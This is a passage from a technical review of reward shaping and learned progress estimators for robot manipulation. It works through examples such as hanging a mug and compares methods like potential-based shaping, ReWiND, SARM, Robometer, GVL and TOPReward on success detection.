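| Success reward and shaping, final potential 0 | −0.80 | −0.30 |

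With plain increments alone, trying gains 0.2 half the time and loses 0.5 the other half, so the robot should wait. Trying would be better only if it succeeded more than 71% of the time. If only completion counts, waiting is the wrong choice, because an attempt that ends at 0.8 has failed just as one that ends at 0.3 has. The success reward favors trying by 0.5, and shaping with a final potential of 0 preserves that margin exactly.

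The third row also applies if the designer uses shaping but forgets to set the final potential to 0. Trying is still better than waiting at equal odds, but at odds of one in four it would average −0.075, so the robot would get more reward by waiting, even though waiting never completes the task.

So the claim that the robot will stall holds when finishing puts existing progress at risk and the lost progress can't be recovered soon. Tan and colleagues mention the risk in their main argument but leave it out of their proof, which makes stalling look like a more general problem than it is. If the robot could get back from 0.3 to 0.8 twenty steps after a failed attempt, the failure would reduce its discounted return by only about 0.09 at γ = 0.99, and trying would earn more than stalling under plain increments.

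A true chance of success avoids the trap in a different way. In the same example, the chance is 0.5 before the attempt and 1 or 0 afterward, because a mug that is down for good can no longer be hung. Trying therefore earns 0 on average. Waiting earns nothing until time runs out, when the outcome replaces the estimate and the robot loses 0.5. Trying is therefore better by 0.5, as before. But with plain increments and discounting, the robot can make the loss almost negligible by delaying it. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.5 after 400 steps counts for only 0.009. Potential-based shaping prevents this by penalizing every step of waiting.

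The experimental evidence for the trap comes from one comparison. When Tan and colleagues removed policy-invariant shaping from their full system, success on their three real-world tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, a larger drop than from removing any other component they tested. They report that without the shaping, the robot learned to reach good-enough states and then stagnated.

The drop is too large to dismiss, but its cause is less certain. Tan and colleagues don't specify whether the reduced version kept the success reward. If it did, the robot in the example should still have tried to finish, since finishing scores 0.35 and not finishing scores 0. If it didn't, the experiment removed two things at once, and the missing success reward could account for much of the drop. The missing γ may matter as well. At γ = 0.98, a robot that hovers at 0.8 for 100 steps loses about 0.69 in discounted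 reward under potential-based shaping and nothing under plain increments. A test with the success reward present in both versions would separate these explanations.

### Potentials from classifiers and comparisons

Any function of the state can serve as a potential, so designers can derive one from a model trained for another purpose. In *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) trained a network to judge whether a video of a robot matches a written instruction such as "push the green button". In one version the network is a classifier, and the potential is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch. In another, the network predicts a score, and the correct score for a video cut off after l of its L frames is l/L if the instruction matches and −l/L if it doesn't.

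The difference matters early in an attempt, when it may be impossible to see which object the arm is heading for. Training still requires a classifier to output an answer at that point. The score version's target is then near 0, so training penalizes a wrong guess only slightly.

Goyal and colleagues added these potentials to existing rewards in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They used the 16 of 39 test scenarios where a hand-written dense reward had worked significantly better than a bare success reward. Adding the score version to the hand-written reward raised the average number of successful episodes in a training run from 79.4 to 126.9. With the classifier version, the average was 102.0, which was not a statistically significant gain. The score version also helped when added to the bare success reward.

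Neither version estimates a chance of success. The matching videos all showed a robot completing the task, and the mismatched ones showed a robot completing some other task. A classifier's output between 0 and 1 is a probability only for the distinction it learned, which here was between the right task and other tasks. The training videos included no failed attempts at the right task, so nothing specifically taught the network to lower its output when the robot fumbled.

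Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, build a potential from comparisons instead. Their method, VLM-PBRS, gives a VLM two pictures from the robot's own attempts and asks which better matches the goal. A second network then learns a score r for each picture, such that the probability of preferring picture i to picture j is

exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)].

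The potential is 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r)), except at the end of an attempt, where it is 0. The factor of 0.9 keeps it below the success reward of 1, so the step that completes the task always earns a positive reward. This potential also looks like a probability, but the preferences still don't determine the constant in r. Adding 5 to every r leaves all the preferences unchanged and pushes every potential toward 0.9. The training procedure sets the constant more or less by accident, which is tolerable under potential-based shaping because the potential doesn't have to define success.

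It also means the judgments can be poor. Müller and Kudenko used small VLMs that fit on a single graphics processor, and checked them on 10,000 ordered pairs of pictures for each of seven simulated tasks. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same position. On the four Meta-World tasks, at least 80% of the answers favored the second picture. Even so, policies learned faster with this shaping than with the success reward alone on the five main tasks, and slightly faster on the two where the labels were no better than chance.

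Müller and Kudenko compared VLM-PBRS with an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, which uses the learned score itself as a reward. When they added that score to the same success reward, it helped about as much as VLM-PBRS on two tasks but interfered with learning a good policy on three others. They then replaced the VLM with an artificial labeler that gave the wrong answer every time. With potential-based shaping, policies still learned to open the door, although they tended to learn more slowly at first. As the theory predicts, bad judgments slowed training but didn't change the goal. However, the simulator supplied a correct success reward throughout, and on a real counter someone would have to build that signal.

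### Potentials that change or depend on history

Müller and Kudenko retrain their potential as the robot reaches new states, so Φ changes during training. This can break the cancellation. Suppose the robot arrives at the lined-up position when its potential is 0.6, and retraining then raises the value to 0.7. If the next reward subtracts 0.7, an unexplained −0.1 stays in the total. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* give the form that avoids this,

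γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where the subscript marks the time at which the potential applies. The value subtracted on leaving a state is then the same one that the previous reward added on arrival. VLM-PBRS gets the same result by recomputing the shaping rewards of all stored attempts after each retraining, so that a single version of the potential covers each attempt. Grześ notes that the final potential still has to be 0 when potentials change.

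A potential can also depend on what happened earlier. PixL2R scores the whole video so far, and the averaged estimate of Tan and colleagues builds partly on the previous estimate. The same picture can then have different potentials at different moments. The terms of the sum still cancel, since this requires only one potential per moment, and with a final potential of 0 the total is again the same for every policy. Within an attempt, however, a robot can earn reward by standing still while the estimate rises. If the final potential is 0, the robot loses this reward at the last step. With plain increments, or with a final potential other than 0, it keeps the gain.

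Learning may suffer even when the total reward is right. Tan and colleagues' proof subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, which assumes that each state has one potential. If the policy sees only the current picture, the same action in the same picture can earn different rewards for reasons the policy can't observe. Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by defining the state as the whole sequence of observations, but then the learner needs access to that sequence. For language agents, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, deliberately give up exact cancellation by adding a second discount that leaves intermediate potentials in the return.

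On simple tasks, including the history may not help. When Goyal and colleagues trained PixL2R on only the last frame of each video, policies averaged 133.5 successful episodes, slightly more than the 126.9 with the full sequence. They caution that the full sequence could do better when the last frame doesn't show everything that matters.

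## What does an estimator learn about completion from timestamps on successful demonstrations?

PixL2R's target of l/L, the share of the video that has played so far, is one version of the most common way to teach progress. An estimator needs training examples with correct answers, and the clock supplies them for free. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, give frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames the label t/T, known here as a time label. In a 100-frame video of a person steering the robot to hang the mug, frame 60 gets 0.6. Training then makes the sum

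Σ [R(o₁, …, oₜ, z) − t/T]²

as small as possible, where R is the predicted progress score, o₁ to oₜ are the frames so far and z is the instruction.

Labeling progress by timestamp assumes that each frame is closer to the goal than the one before by the same amount. The labels also come only from successful attempts, so they contain little information about what separates a finished task from an unfinished one.

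### Later means closer

The idea is older than the current VLM-based estimators. In *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate how many actions remain before the goal, and rewarded the agent for each rise in estimated proximity. Earlier methods rewarded an agent for being hard to tell apart from an expert, but the networks that judged this often relied on details unrelated to the task. Predicting proximity on a continuous scale requires more information about the task.

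They also noted that when the estimator learns from demonstrations alone, its estimate can be far too high in states the expert never visited, and a policy can exploit that. Their method therefore keeps retraining the estimator on the agent's own attempts and subtracts a penalty where the estimate is uncertain.

Even on successful demonstrations, the clock can give conflicting answers. Suppose two people steer the robot through the mug task, and one of them fumbles with the handle:

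| | Quick demonstration | Slow demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Frames until the mug is gripped | 20 | 170 |
| Frames from gripped to lined up with a peg | 30 | 30 |
| Frames from lined up to hanging | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 250 |
| Time label when lined up | 50/100 = 0.5 | 200/250 = 0.8 |

The mug is in the same place in both videos, and the same work remains. The labels differ because the second person was slower in only one part of the task. If the second person had done everything at half speed, every state would have the same label in both videos.

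If the network receives only the current picture, it minimizes squared error by returning the average, 0.65. A network that receives the whole video so far can fit the training data better by learning to return 0.8 when the mug is lined up after a lot of fumbling. This is a problem if the model is later used to reward a robot, because the robot would get a higher score for reaching the same position after more fumbling.

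The conflict can be larger on real tasks. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in videos of people steering a robot to fold T-shirts, time labels for a fully flattened shirt range from 0.2 to 0.8, because flattening takes much longer in some videos than in others.

### Why the finish is hard to learn

The progress label on every training video reaches 1 at the end, whatever the task. An estimator could therefore fit the labels well by tracking elapsed time and ignoring what happens in the video, but it would then also give a failed attempt a score near 1 at the end. ReWiND tries to prevent this by marking the position of only the first frame. The network needs some information about frame order, for example to tell pushing from pulling, but if every frame were marked, it could infer progress from the markers. Marking every frame raised the correlation between predicted values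 and frame order on successful videos of new tasks from 0.79 to 0.85, but lowered the correlation for ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from 0.82 to 0.71.

The estimator may also not learn to detect whether the gripper has let go, because the last step is too short to add much to the training error. Suppose opening the gripper takes the last two of 100 frames. When the mug is on the peg but the gripper is still closed, the label is 0.98, so scoring the task as finished adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to the squared error. The disagreement between the two demonstrations above leaves a squared error of 0.15² = 0.0225 for the lined-up mug, more than fifty times as much.

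Timestamp labels also rise during pauses. If a person hesitates for 10 frames in a 100-frame video, the label increases by 0.1 while nothing moves. Training on these labels makes the estimator more likely to predict small positive changes for a motionless robot, the error that produced drift in the earlier examples.

Recordings that continue after the task is finished make the end point even less clear. If the mug is hung at frame 100 but the camera runs until frame 125, the label is 0.8 when the task is completed and rises to 1.0 while the mug hangs there. To limit this problem, *Robometer* checked 10 videos from each data source to find where the task ended.

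The largest gap is the lack of failures. No successful demonstration shows the mug on the floor, the wrong mug on the peg, or an empty gripper making the right movements, so the time labels don't determine what an estimator should return for any of them. In one *Robometer* test on videos from scenes outside the training data, a version trained only to predict progress scored successful attempts on average just 0.08 higher at the end than failed ones. That difference leaves almost no room for a threshold between success and failure.

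Zhang, Luo and colleagues decided against such a threshold because the range of scores varies across new tasks. One finished task might reach 0.9 and another 0.7. Instead, a person watches the robot during training on new tasks and signals success, and the policy then receives a bonus.

### Playing the video backward

ReWiND rewinds successful demonstrations to produce something like failures. It plays a demonstration up to a random frame i and then runs it backward for k frames, so a video of a robot gripping a cup can look as though the robot gripped it and then lost its grip. The label rises to i/T, where T is the number of frames in the demonstration, and falls during the rewind. If a 100-frame mug video plays to frame 60 and then rewinds to frame 40, the label rises from 0 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.4.

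Rewound videos help the estimator learn the order of states within an attempt, because they give it examples in which later states are further from completion. In a simulation test on 17 new tasks, removing these videos lowered the correlation for ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from 0.82 to 0.56.

Rewinding a demonstration reuses its time labels in reverse, so the scale doesn't change, and neither does the end point. Rewinding also can't produce a state that the demonstration never contained. A reversed grasp looks like a mug returning neatly to the counter, while a real drop may leave the mug on its side under the rack.

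ReWiND also pairs videos with instructions for other tasks and sets every label in these pairs to 0. If the instruction is "open the drawer", a successful video of hanging a mug should score 0 throughout. This discourages the estimator from rewarding smooth, purposeful movement that has nothing to do with the instruction. But the labels are 0 even when the video shows partial progress. Under "put the mug on the shelf", a robot that grips the mug has made some progress, even if it then carries the mug to the rack.

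### Labels based on stages

Chen and colleagues deal with the conflicting labels by dividing the task into stages. People watch each demonstration and mark where each stage starts and ends. Stage k then gets a fixed share of the scale, αₖ, equal to the average fraction of the video that it takes up across all the demonstrations. A frame in stage k gets the label

y = α₁ + … + αₖ₋₁ + αₖτ,

where τ runs from 0 at the start of the stage to 1 at its end.

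In the two mug demonstrations, gripping takes 20% of one video and 68% of the other, an average of 44%. Moving the mug until it lines up with a peg takes 30% and 12%, an average of 21%. The lined-up mug therefore gets 0.44 + 0.21 = 0.65 in both videos.

This makes the scale consistent at the boundaries between stages. A stage still gets a larger share if people tend to be slow at it. Within a stage, the label still rises with elapsed time, so halfway through the 170 frames of fumbling it is 0.22, although the gripper may be no closer to holding the mug than at the start.

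Chen and colleagues tested SARM on 36 attempts by a real robot to fold a T-shirt, with 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. SARM classified 35 correctly, compared with 27 for a ReWiND model trained on the same data. Both recognized all 12 successes, so SARM's advantage came from the other 24 attempts. SARM also had about half the squared error of ReWiND on held-out demonstrations, but the correct answers in that test came from the stage annotations, which favors SARM.

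SARM's training demonstrations excluded those with serious mistakes, so it still needs rewound videos to learn that progress can fall. Without the rewound videos, it classified only 30 attempts correctly, although its error on demonstrations was slightly lower. The test counted an attempt as a success if its score ended above 0.8 and averaged more than 0.6 over the last third. Such a rule is easier to set when all the videos show one task divided in the same way than to transfer to new tasks, whose scores may cover a different range.

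*ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi et al., 2026) extends labels of this kind to many tasks by having a large VLM mark the stages. Its data covers about 400,000 robot recordings with 60 million frames. Because the tasks vary so much, the stage shares are calculated separately for each video. Each stage gets a weight equal to its length divided by the average stage length, limited to between 0.75 and 1.25. Its share is that weight divided by the sum of the weights for all stages in the video.

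In the slow mug demonstration, the three stages have relative lengths of 2.04, 0.36 and 0.60, which the limits turn into 1.25, 0.75 and 0.75. The first two stages make up 2.00/2.75 = 0.73 of the total. The same calculation for the quick demonstration gives 0.57. The labels for the lined-up mug compare as follows:

| Method | Quick demonstration | Slow demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Time label | 0.50 | 0.80 |
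| ProcVLM | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| SARM | 0.65 | 0.65 |

ProcVLM roughly halves the disagreement in this example without requiring a shared set of stages for every demonstration of a task.

Within a stage, ProcVLM distributes progress according to how much the picture changes from frame to frame. A pause therefore adds almost no progress, whereas time labels and SARM's labels keep rising through it. But waving the arm or dropping an object still adds progress, because the formula depends on the size of a change and not its direction. If a person drops the mug and picks it up again during a demonstration, the label rises the whole time.

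ProcVLM does more to identify when a task is complete. Before it gives a score, it writes out the current stage and the remaining actions. If a mug is on the peg but the gripper is still closed around it, the correct answer includes opening the gripper, even if that takes only a few frames. Feng and colleagues tested ProcVLM on real robot attempts after showing it one successful demonstration per task. It detected success with a Matthews correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The correlation fell to 0.76 without the written reasoning, and to 0.69 without either the reasoning or the large-scale training on stages. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the training data, although the reasoning helps a little. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on how well the VLM divides each task into stages.

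### Failures made from successes

Changing the instruction can also turn a success into a failure. Lee and colleagues used this method to build the training data for RoboReward. A VLM describes a successful video in detail, and language models then propose other instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction is to place the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Finally, a VLM discards examples where the instruction or the grade doesn't fit the video.

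The grades describe the state at the end of the video:

| Grade | State at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | no relevant change |
| 2 | a small but insufficient change |
| 3 | good progress, but major or multiple requirements unmet |
| 4 | only one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | every requirement met |

Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points and grade what the robot had achieved by then. A mug video that stops just before the gripper opens could be graded 4, one full grade below the finish, whereas a time label would make the two states almost indistinguishable.

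Grading each video this way fixes the end point more directly than the methods above, because grade 5 means that the instruction has been met rather than that the video has ended. It also replaces the time scale with a coarse scale based on requirements. It puts less emphasis on the order of states within an attempt, since each video has only one grade.

The training set contains 45,072 graded videos, including human-scored attempts by real policies. Lee and colleagues' smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.845 grades when trained on all of this data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without either kind of artificial failure. On test attempts from the same source as the real failures, adding the artificial failures made almost no difference. Real failures from one type of robot were apparently enough for that type but not for others.

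Even the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.665 grades. Only one grade separates a near miss from a success, so errors of this size can easily affect whether a task is judged complete.

Editing the images can produce failures that neither rewinding nor new instructions can. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) alter frames from successful recordings so that the robot grips nothing, handles the wrong object or doesn't let go at the end. Frame i of T, counting from 0, has the label g = i/(T − 1), and a version altered to show a failure gets −g. Versions with harmless changes, such as a different background or a partly hidden object, keep the label g, so the estimator also learns to ignore those changes.

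If a gripper holding the mug above the rack scores 0.5, an empty gripper in the same position scores −0.5. An estimator trained this way should no longer reward a robot for making the right movements without the mug. Hops still work when the scale extends down to −1. Recovering from −0.6 to 0.6 covers 1.2 of the 1.6 between the starting point and the goal, a hop of 0.75.

The negative labels separate invalid states from valid ones, but their size still comes from timestamps, which can be a poor guide to how much work remains. A robot that has put the mug on the peg but hasn't let go might get −0.95, which marks the state as the furthest from the goal in the whole attempt, although the robot only has to open its gripper. A robot that closed its gripper on nothing at the start might get −0.2 and still have the whole task ahead of it. Xu and colleagues say the negative values are a training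 device, not literal percentages of completion.

Adding the altered frames to training helped an estimator that didn't use the episode's history. On three simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues found that this raised average policy success from 72.2% to 80.6%. On a real robot that had to make repeated insertions, the same change raised successes only from 46 to 50 out of 80. The gain may have been smaller there because the main difficulty was keeping track of how many insertions the robot had already made.

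### Learning from real failures

Untrained policies constantly produce real failures, but these are hard to label with exact progress scores. *Robometer* instead compares whole videos of the same task. It ranks a successful demonstration above a failed attempt, so the failure needs no progress labels.

The model has separate outputs for progress and preference. For successful demonstrations, the progress output learns from time labels. It divides the progress scale into 10 bins, assigns each a probability, and returns the probability-weighted average. If a lined-up mug is labeled both 0.5 and 0.8, the bins can represent both values, but the reported score would be their average, 0.65. The preference output takes two videos and returns the probability p that the first is better. Its training loss is −log p if the first is better and −log(1 − p) otherwise. Both videos are eight frames long,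 so the model can't use length as a clue.

The two outputs share one underlying network, so learning to compare attempts also changes the progress scores. The table shows results on videos from new scenes. Ranking is the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between final scores and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The gap is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

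| Training | Ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and preferences, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Preferences helped even without real failures, because the model could still compare successes with rewound videos and videos of other tasks. These comparisons mainly correct how the model ranks attempts. The scale still comes from time labels, and preferring one video over another doesn't establish that either shows a completed task. The gap of 0.32 is four times as large as before but still modest on a scale from 0 to 1. Robometer has a separate output for success.

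Preferences also don't identify the moment a failed attempt went wrong. If a robot carries the mug to the rack and drops it at the end, the comparison with a successful demonstration counts against the whole video, even though most of the movements were right. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan et al., 2026) therefore compares moments within a single attempt, such as those just before and just after a drop.

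They started from about 100,000 recordings of real robots and marked where progress stalled, fell or recovered. A VLM and human annotators did this independently, and on one set of 8,146 attempts they agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time. For a drop followed by a recovery, the training loss for a frame in between is

[p − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m]², or 0 if the expression in brackets is negative,

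where p is the score for that frame, pₐ the score before the drop, pᵣ the score after the recovery and m a margin. Suppose that pₐ = 0.60, pᵣ = 0.55 and m = 0.1. Any score up to 0.45 for the dropped mug then has no penalty, while a score of 0.50 costs 0.05² = 0.0025. Similar rules keep the score nearly level during a stall, and stop it from rising when a failed attempt makes no further progress.

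Because such rules determine only the order, Nie and colleagues combine them with time labels from successful attempts without such events, counting only the frames from the start of the task to its completion. They compared three versions of an estimator already trained on time labels. The first column gives the share of order rules each version satisfied on failed attempts with a lasting loss of progress, and the second gives the average gap between an attempt's highest and lowest scores.

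| Further training | Rules satisfied | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Order rules only | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Both | 54.5% | 0.510 |

When training used only the order rules, the scores fell to almost 0. A likely reason is that training treats the scores before and after an event as fixed, so it can satisfy the rules about drops and failed attempts only by pushing other scores down. The resulting order was the best of the three, but a reward based on these scores would be too small to have much effect beside a success reward of 1.

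The combined version also produced better policies, which succeeded 36.7% of the time on average over the course of training on four simulated tasks. The average was 19.6% with time labels alone and 19.4% with time labels and preferences between attempts. The last figure is consistent with the gains in *Robometer*'s table because that table measured how well the estimator ranks whole attempts. A policy that learns from changes in progress also needs a signal that shows which movements caused a loss of progress.

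Even the combined version violated almost half the order rules, so it often failed to register lost progress. It also doesn't set the end point. The policies received a separate reward for success, and the progress scores served only as a potential.

### Counting the steps that remain

An alternative is to return to the original idea of goal proximity and label each frame with the number of steps left. In both mug demonstrations, 50 frames remain when the mug is lined up, so the labels agree without any stages, regardless of earlier fumbling. Several recent models take a similar approach. RynnValue, described by Nie and colleagues, learns the time left until completion from timestamps, and *Robometer* lists two other projects that estimate distance to the goal.

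Steps-to-go labels have a natural end point, since 0 always means that nothing remains to be done. Past delays do not affect them, but delays still to come do. If a person lines up the mug and then hesitates for 150 frames, the same state is labeled 200 steps from the finish instead of 50, and the count falls throughout the pause. Working at half speed doubles every steps-to-go label but leaves time labels unchanged. If the camera keeps running for 25 frames after the mug is hanging, the label at the moment of success is 25 instead of 0.

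Averaging over many attempts helps because it gives the typical time remaining from a given state. This average should rise after a drop, since hanging a mug usually takes longer when it starts on the counter than when it is already above the rack. The method works only if the data includes enough drops, and an attempt that never succeeds has no number of steps remaining until success.

One solution is a label that shrinks as the number of remaining steps, n, grows, such as 0.99ⁿ. This label is 1 at the finish, 0.61 with 50 steps left and 0 for an attempt that never finishes. If half of all attempts finish 50 steps after lining up the mug and the other half never finish, the average label at that point is 0.30. The average reflects both speed and the chance of success, so it is closer than a time label to the potential that theory recommends. The label is still 0.98 when the mug is in a closed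 gripper two steps from the end.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes the 2021 goal-proximity method as labeling demonstration states with values that decay exponentially with distance from the goal. The method also pushes estimates for the agent's own attempts toward 0. This supplies the low scores that the demonstrations lack, but it applies to every state outside them, including those on a better route. A robot that found a quicker way to hang the mug would therefore get lower scores along the new path, which discourages it from exploring such shortcuts.

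## Does a good progress curve mean that success is detected?

Researchers usually grade a progress estimator by whether its scores rise steadily over a successful video. The standard measure is the value-order correlation (VOC) used earlier for VLAC, which Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024). For n frames without ties,

VOC = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

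where d is the difference between a frame's position in time and its rank by score. VOC is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose an estimator scores two attempts at the mug task correctly:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug ends up hanging | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mug ends up lined up with a peg | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

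The scores rise at every frame in both rows, so every d is 0 and both attempts have a VOC of 1. The attempts differ in their final score, which ranking the frames discards. A visible stall lowers VOC only slightly. If the score reaches 0.6 at frame 4 and the robot then freezes, VOC is 0.94 when tied frames share a rank. If the estimator adds even 0.001 per frame while the robot stands still, VOC returns to 1.

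Trained models show the same problem. The first two rows of the table come from *Robometer*'s test on videos of new scenes, and the last two from its test on RoboFAC, a dataset of successful and failed robot attempts. As before, the ranking correlation and the gap are calculated from final scores.

| Model | VOC | Ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, progress training only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
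| Robometer, full training | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL, trained on RoboFAC | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Robometer, not trained on RoboFAC | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Full training improves ranking and gap but barely raises VOC. On RoboFAC, choosing the model with the higher VOC would have meant choosing the one that gave successes and failures almost the same final score.

### Reversed videos and other measures

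An estimator that only reported elapsed time would have a VOC of 1 on every video. Zhai and colleagues guard against this by also scoring the reversed videos described earlier and combining the forward and reversed scores as a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). This estimator would score +1 forward and −1 reversed, so the check exposes it.

The check doesn't detect the stalled attempt. A good estimator orders the frames of both mug attempts correctly in either direction, so both still get the full score. VLAC did produce less orderly curves on failures. With one reference example in its input, its combined score averaged 0.89 on RoboFAC's successful videos and 0.44 on the failed ones. These averages don't show how many failed videos would pass a given cutoff.

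Mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and correct scores, is one measure that captures what VOC omits. An estimator that returns 1.0 for the lined-up mug has an error of 0.4 on that frame, however well it orders the other frames. But someone has to supply the correct scores, and on successful demonstrations these are often time labels.

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. On the two mug attempts, the final progress score has an ROC-AUC of 1 and VOC has 0.5.

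Precision and recall apply once there is a threshold for accepting an attempt as successful. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successes that the detector accepted.

### Success detection by unshuffling frames

Ma and colleagues nevertheless used VOC itself to detect success. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), asks a general-purpose VLM for a completion percentage for each of 30 frames from a video. When the frames were in order, the VLM tended to return a steadily rising curve whatever the video showed. GVL therefore shuffles them so that the VLM has to judge each frame by its content. The first frame stays in place as a known start, because many videos would look just as plausible backward.

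Their detector relies on the idea that failed attempts are harder to put back in order. A robot that fumbles or retries produces many similar pictures, and the VLM's scores for them won't match their order in time. The detector accepts an attempt if its VOC is at least 0.5.

The test used six simulated two-armed tasks, with about 1,000 attempts per task from a policy that succeeded roughly half the time. The VLM was Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, it was also shown the whole video and asked whether the task had succeeded.

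| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GVL with one example | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Direct question | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

Accepting every attempt would have an accuracy of about 0.5, so GVL's scores carry information about success. Its advantage over the direct question is harder to judge. If half the attempts succeed and a detector accepts 73% of the successful ones, its precision can't fall below 0.42, even if it also accepts every failure. So the reported precision of 0.33 can't come from a single pool of attempts with that success rate. It may be an average over tasks with very different results.

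Shuffling the frames was essential, because when Ma and colleagues left them in order, successful and failed attempts had nearly the same distribution of VOC. With shuffling, VOC on failures was spread roughly evenly between −1 and 1. An even spread would put a quarter of failures above 0.5, close to the 29% that the first row of the table implies.

Some of these errors would remain with a perfect estimator. If the robot carries the mug all the way to the peg and drops it back on the counter in the last of 30 frames, VOC is 0.81 and the detector accepts the attempt. If the robot drops the mug twice just short of the peg and hangs it on the third try, with ten frames per try, VOC is about 0.34 and the detector rejects a success. These errors occur because VOC depends on how smoothly the whole attempt went rather than on the state at the end, which determines success. Ma and colleagues also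 note that VOC is a poor fit for repetitive tasks such as wiping or stirring, where the frames have no unique order.

### Reading the probability of "True"

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, get an absolute score from a general-purpose VLM without asking it for a number. They show it the video so far, followed by a statement that the robot in the video completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. Before a VLM writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. TOPReward takes the logarithm of the probability of "True" as its score:

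r = log p("True").

The score is 0 if the VLM is certain that the answer is "True" and becomes more negative as the probability of "True" falls. Repeating the question for longer and longer portions of the video gives a curve. The method needs no training, but the word "True" was chosen using success labels, because it separated successful from failed attempts better than other words did.

Chen and colleagues rescale each episode's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then use the rescaled scores to draw progress curves and compute VOC. The made-up example below shows how this rescaling affects a failed attempt.

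| | Early | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: probability of "True" | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Success: raw score | −6.9 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| Success: rescaled | 0 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Failure: probability of "True" | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Failure: raw score | −6.9 | −5.5 | −3.9 |
| Failure: rescaled | 0 | 0.46 | 1 |

At the end of the failed attempt, the VLM gives "True" a probability of only 2%, but the rescaled curve still peaks at 1, as it does for every episode whose scores vary. Only the raw scores, −0.2 and −3.9, show that one attempt probably succeeded and the other probably didn't. Rescaling also requires the highest and lowest scores of the whole episode, so it can't run while the robot is still working. When the test contains only successes, rescaling makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it sets the ends of the curve to the values they should have. This lowers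 TOPReward's mean absolute error on successful episodes, which is 0.126.

The raw score isn't a calibrated probability of success either. On 150 successful episodes with the correct instruction, it averaged −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.19. A detector that required a probability above 0.5 would probably reject many of these episodes, so a user has to set the threshold using labeled attempts.

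For success detection, Chen and colleagues add two scores. The first is the average of log p("True") − log p("False") over the last three portions of the video, minus the same average over the first three. The second comes from a separate yes-or-no question about the full video. Before adding the scores, they put both on a common scale using the mean and spread across all the test episodes. The first score measures a rise, so it has the missing-constant problem again, because an attempt that begins with the mug nearly on the peg has less room to rise. The second score supplies an absolute judgment.

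They tested this score on 279 episodes, of which 150 were successes and 129 were failures:

| Method | Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, Qwen3-VL 8B | VOC | 0.728 |
| Robometer, 4B | trained success output | 0.930 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL 8B | combined score | 0.939 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL 32B | combined score | 0.965 |

GVL and the smaller TOPReward used the same VLM, so the difference between them comes from the method. At 8 billion parameters, TOPReward and Robometer are too close to separate, since an ROC-AUC near 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.016 with this many episodes. Still, it is notable that a VLM with no robot-specific training matched an output trained to detect success. The test reports only the combination of token probabilities over time and the extra yes-or-no question, so it is unclear how much each contributed to this result.

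The two VLMs also rank differently on VOC and success detection. On the successful episodes of the same benchmark, the larger VLM had a lower VOC than the smaller one (0.864 versus 0.942), but it was better at telling successes from failures.

### Turning curves into verdicts

Tan and colleagues tested success judgments more directly. They collected 60 real attempts at each of three tasks: stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desktop. For each task, 20 attempts succeeded, 20 partly succeeded and 20 failed. The evaluator had to sort each attempt into one of these categories, so guessing would be correct a third of the time.

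| Evaluator | Correct out of 180 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC, 2B | 61 | 33.9% |
| GVL | 67 | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 | 151 | 83.9% |
| Robo-Dopamine, one camera | 151 | 83.9% |
| Robo-Dopamine, several cameras | 167 | 92.8% |

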